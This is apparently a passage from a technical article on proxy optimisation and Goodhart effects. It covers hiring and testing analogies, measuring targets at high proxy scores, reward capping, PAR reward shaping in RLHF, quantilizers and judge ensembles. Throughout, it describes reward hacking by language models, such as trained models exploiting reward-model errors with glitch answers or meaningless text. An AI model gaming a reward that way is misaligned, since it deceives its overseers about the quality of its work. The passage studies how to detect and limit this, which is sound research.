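Suppose instead that nobody gets bored, and above a score of 1 honest applicants' average performance keeps rising by 0.6 for each standard deviation. Some applicants cheat by seeing the test in advance, and their average performance is −1. If cheaters make up none of the applicants who score 1, 27% of those who score 2 and 57% of those who score 3, average performance at each of these scores is the same as before. With suitable shares of cheaters at the scores in between, the employer would see an identical hump, but would need to replace the test rather than hire people with lower scores, as they would if boredom were the cause.

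This ambiguity affects every experiment that only selects among existing answers, because the result depends only on the conditional mean curve. Training adds other possible causes. The table shows what each set of results supports and leaves unsettled.

| Results | Mechanism they support | What they leave unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model errors that grow or become more common as answers get more extreme | Whether the cause is a bend, a heavy tail or an overrated feature such as length |
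| Rafailov and colleagues | Training that shifts probability to answers nobody compared | How much of the decline this explains in real language models |
| Aouad and colleagues | Limited preference data that cap the gain | Whether the target falls after the peak |
| Khalaf and colleagues | A gold score that falls at the highest proxy ranks | Why it falls there |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Limits on behaviour that force trade-offs | How often such limits cause the decline in large systems |

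## Finding the shape and correcting for it

In the hiring example, the employer must discover that performance falls at high scores before choosing a remedy. A random sample of past cases is a poor way to discover this, because it contains few of the high-scoring cases that strong selection will pick.

### Measuring where selection leads

In the second job, performance peaks at a test score of 1.5. Suppose 10,000 applicants have taken the test, which is cheap, but the employer can measure performance only through paid trials. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten applicants from the top 1% of scores and 90 from the next 9%. The top 1% truly perform 0.27 worse on average than the next 9%, but with only ten sampled, the standard error of the difference is 0.25. The top group would appear to do better in about one sample in seven.

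If the employer instead gives trials to all 100 people in the top 1% and to 100 from the next 9%, the standard error falls to 0.11. The difference is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the employer runs only a fifth as many trials.

Choosing people by score doesn't bias the estimate, because the number of people the employer tries out at each score doesn't change the average performance at that score. Choosing them by a manager's recommendation could bias it, since managers may recommend people who perform unusually well for their score. The sample also has to include scores as high as those the employer will select. An employer who plans to pick the top scorer out of 10,000 people learns little from the average performance of the top 1%.

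### A second proxy

If the target is too expensive to measure even a few hundred times, the employer can select people on one proxy, then average their scores on a second proxy with independent error. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so this average estimates their true level if the second test has no bias of its own. A fresh test could also separate the two explanations for the hump in the hiring example. People who had seen the first test in advance would score much lower on the second, while people who get bored at work would not.

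The second proxy works as a check only while nobody selects on it. If the employer starts hiring on the sum of both scores, the people hired will have been lucky on both, and the employer will need a third test to check the result.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study how to measure the error of AI judges when the benchmark is noisy too. Let e be a judge's error and η the benchmark's. The gap between their scores is e − η, so with independent errors its variance is Var(e) + Var(η), and the judge looks worse than it is. With two benchmarks whose errors are independent of each other and of the judge's,

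Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

and the benchmark noise drops out. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it at every noise level.

Real benchmarks may not be good enough for this. Afrin and Shihab used two AI models from different families as benchmarks and compared their scores. The rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was probably a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical guarantee for selected answers, but it was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that a precise guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

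### What only an experiment can show

None of these measurements measures a response curve. The trials show how people who scored 2.5 unaided perform at work, not how someone would perform after coaching raised their score from 1 to 2.5. To find out, the employer could offer coaching to a random half of the applicants, give trials to some people from each half, and compare the two groups' performance at work rather than their scores.

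Training an AI system on a proxy is also an intervention, so developers need to measure the target on the trained system's answers, not just the original system's. Even an experiment can mislead if it ends before people adapt, as in the first year of the inflation example.

### Replacing the proxy with the expected target

Once the employer has an estimate of the conditional mean curve h, they can rank people by h(score) instead of the score. In the second job, this puts people who scored about 1.5 first. If h is right, any group chosen by score, including the top of this new ranking, will on average perform as well as h predicts.

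If h always rises, the correction doesn't change the ranking within one test, but it still matters when some scores are more reliable than others. In the school where learning has a standard deviation of 20 points, a long test with an error of 10 points has a slope of 0.8, and a short test with an error of 20 points has a slope of 0.5. A pupil who scores 30 points above average on the short test is expected to be 15 points above average in learning. A pupil who scores 25 points above average on the long test is expected to be 20 points above average in learning, and is the better choice despite the lower score.

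An estimated h also has errors, usually largest where data are scarce, and choosing the point where it is highest tends to select an overestimate. Correcting for h also does not help when the proxy leaves out a component of the target. In the earlier comparison of schools, h rose with arithmetic throughout, so a school that followed it would still have cut reasoning.

When the proxy omits part of the target, the proxy itself has to change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show a person two runs, one from a system trained on the current proxy and one from a reference policy, and ask which the person prefers. Their method learns a correction from the answers, adds it to the proxy, retrains the system and repeats, so the comparisons come from the region where optimisation leads, as in the trials of top-scoring applicants. Where a preference contradicts the proxy, the method favours lowering the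 rejected run's score over raising the preferred run's.

In all four simulated tasks, the repaired proxy produced a policy better than the reference policy. However, the preferences came from the true reward function, not from people. In the pandemic task, a person who overlooked the political cost of lockdowns when writing the proxy might also overlook it when comparing runs. In the diabetes task, much longer training on the repaired proxy made the results worse.

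### When capping the score makes a difference

A strictly increasing transformation of the score never changes which case ranks first, so it can't help someone who picks only the top case. It can help when a system maximises its average score minus a KL penalty. The ideal solution is then exponential reweighting, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^(score/λ)

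where λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Original probability | Score | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Glitch | 0.1% | 10 | −5 |

The average target starts at 0.19. The next table shows what optimisation does to it.

| Score used | Penalty λ | Share of glitches | Average target |
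| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 1 | 93% | −4.6 |
| Capped at 3 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.83 |
| Capped at 3 | 0.1 | 99.6% | −5.0 |
| Capped at 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.87 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.93 |

A cap of 3 preserves the ranking and still prevents most of the damage when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the glitch's remaining one-point advantage is enough to make it more common than good answers. A cap of 2 removes that advantage, so the glitch stays about a hundredth as common as good answers under any penalty.

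Best-of-1,000 would have at least one glitch to choose from 63% of the time, and it would then pick one whether it used the raw score or the cap of 3. The cap of 2 would help because it is not strictly increasing, so good answers would tie with glitches and a random choice among them would usually land on a good one. But any cap also stops the optimiser from searching for answers that are truly better than the cap.

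### Reward shaping in language models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested such transformations in training. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Their own transformation, called PAR, compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer from the starting model:

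reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. Raising r from the reference score to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from five points above to six adds only 0.004. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won against the starting model, adjusted for length. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the comparisons.

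| Reward used in training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a similar S-shaped curve, with no lower limit | 47.6% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
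| PAR | 70.8% |

The model trained on the raw score produced almost meaningless text. For example, when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and space-related words. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the model learns to earn higher scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced the problem.

Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimated preference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but more weakly above that. PAR reaches 0.8 when an answer scores only 1.4 points above the reference, and higher scores add little to the reward after that.

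The shape of the reward explains only part of the result. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 is a linear transformation at each moment, yet it came close to PAR. Shrinking every score while leaving the KL penalty alone has much the same effect as strengthening the penalty. But in a second pass through the training data, the win rates of the rescaled score and the averaged model fell, while PAR's held up.

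Some of the benefit also seems to come from steadier training. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which partly undoes any compression. In the GRPO runs on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended at about 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, which showed no reward hacking, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

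Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the timing of early stopping matters less. The only human evidence comes from two of the researchers, who rated 200 answers from PAR training and agreed with the AI judge about three quarters of the time.

### Choosing at random from the top

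A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, limits the damage from errors in the proxy even when no one knows where those errors are. It ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take by their proxy scores. It then draws one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely the source was to take it. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth.

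Let p(a) be the probability that the source takes action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer never takes an action with probability greater than p(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm from the source

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times the expected harm of the source, however wrong the proxy is. No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. To guarantee this bound for every possible pattern of harm, a method can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, and the quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions by that full factor.

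In the example with glitches, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives an average target of 1.93, the same as the cap of 2 gives with a weak penalty. With q = 0.01 the average falls to 1.3, and with q = 0.001 the model produces only glitches and the target is −5. Best-of-10 has the same bound as the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it raises a normally distributed proxy by 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer.

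The bound's usefulness depends on the source. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, also warns about repeated choices. If harm comes from a particular combination of three decisions, quantilizing each one separately with q = 0.1 can make that combination 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing can also fail when ordinary actions cause large harms that are offset by large benefits, because a quantilizer might multiply the harms by ten without keeping the benefits.

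Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a useful guarantee on performance requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, and in all three they did better than systems that fully optimised the proxy. In one game, the aim was to make a simulated robot hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. Only the strictest quantilizer in that game did much better than imitating the human players, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

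One of those two games was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that a quantilizer can sample exactly from the source, but these quantilizers had to learn from recorded play. The top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

### Pessimism and groups of judges

A pessimistic score is an estimate of the target minus an allowance for how wrong the estimate might be. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on different parts of the data and uses the lowest of their scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on a technique for spotting unfamiliar inputs, in which one network learns to predict another's output and does worse on inputs unlike those it learned from. The paper proves that this kind of caution can beat best-of-n, but only in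 a deliberately simplified setting.

Pessimism can also come from the penalty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a chi-squared penalty, which makes an answer's weight grow in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off. With this method, drawing more candidates does not lower performance. In the example, a chi-squared penalty with the cut-off at zero gives the glitch five times the weight multiplier of a good answer, while a KL penalty with λ = 1 gives it about 3,000 times the multiplier.

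Selection that is too cautious wastes good candidates. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the chi-squared method didn't eventually decline as best-of-n did, but it stopped improving early. Their adaptive method estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and uses that estimate to move between exponential and proportional weights. It peaked higher than the chi-squared method and didn't decline later, though the tail estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

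Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, at which an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

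Errors that all the judges share do not make their scores differ. If three judges each give an answer 8, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with every judge overrating it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, because the lowest is also 8.

They also tested five judges on school mathematics, using 32 answers per problem from a small model that was right only 3% of the time. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score across the five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0%. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge gave 10.8%, and using the best single judge gave 7.5%. None of these differences was statistically clear. Five judges did beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points, but a perfect judge would have found a correct answer for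 37% of the problems. This was one task with one weak model, so the results may not generalize to stronger systems.

### Which correction fits which shape

Designers can make a measure harder to game. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses keeping metrics secret, randomising them, using several and specifying them only afterwards. These methods don't help when the relationship between proxy and target changes without any gaming, as when drivers following honest navigation advice congest the recommended road.

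| Shape | What addresses it | What does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bend | Measuring the target at high proxy values and choosing by the estimated curve | A strictly increasing transformation, when picking the top case |
| Threshold | Measuring on both sides of a break, or replacing a pass mark with an average | Fitting a smooth curve to data from one side |
| Missing component | Adding the component to the proxy, with diminishing returns if the target has them | Averaging more judges that all leave it out |
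| Heavy-tailed error | A quantilizer, or a low cap when maximising an average | A KL penalty on the raw score |
| Moving curve | An experiment that lasts until people have adapted, plus secrecy or randomisation against gaming | More records from before the change |
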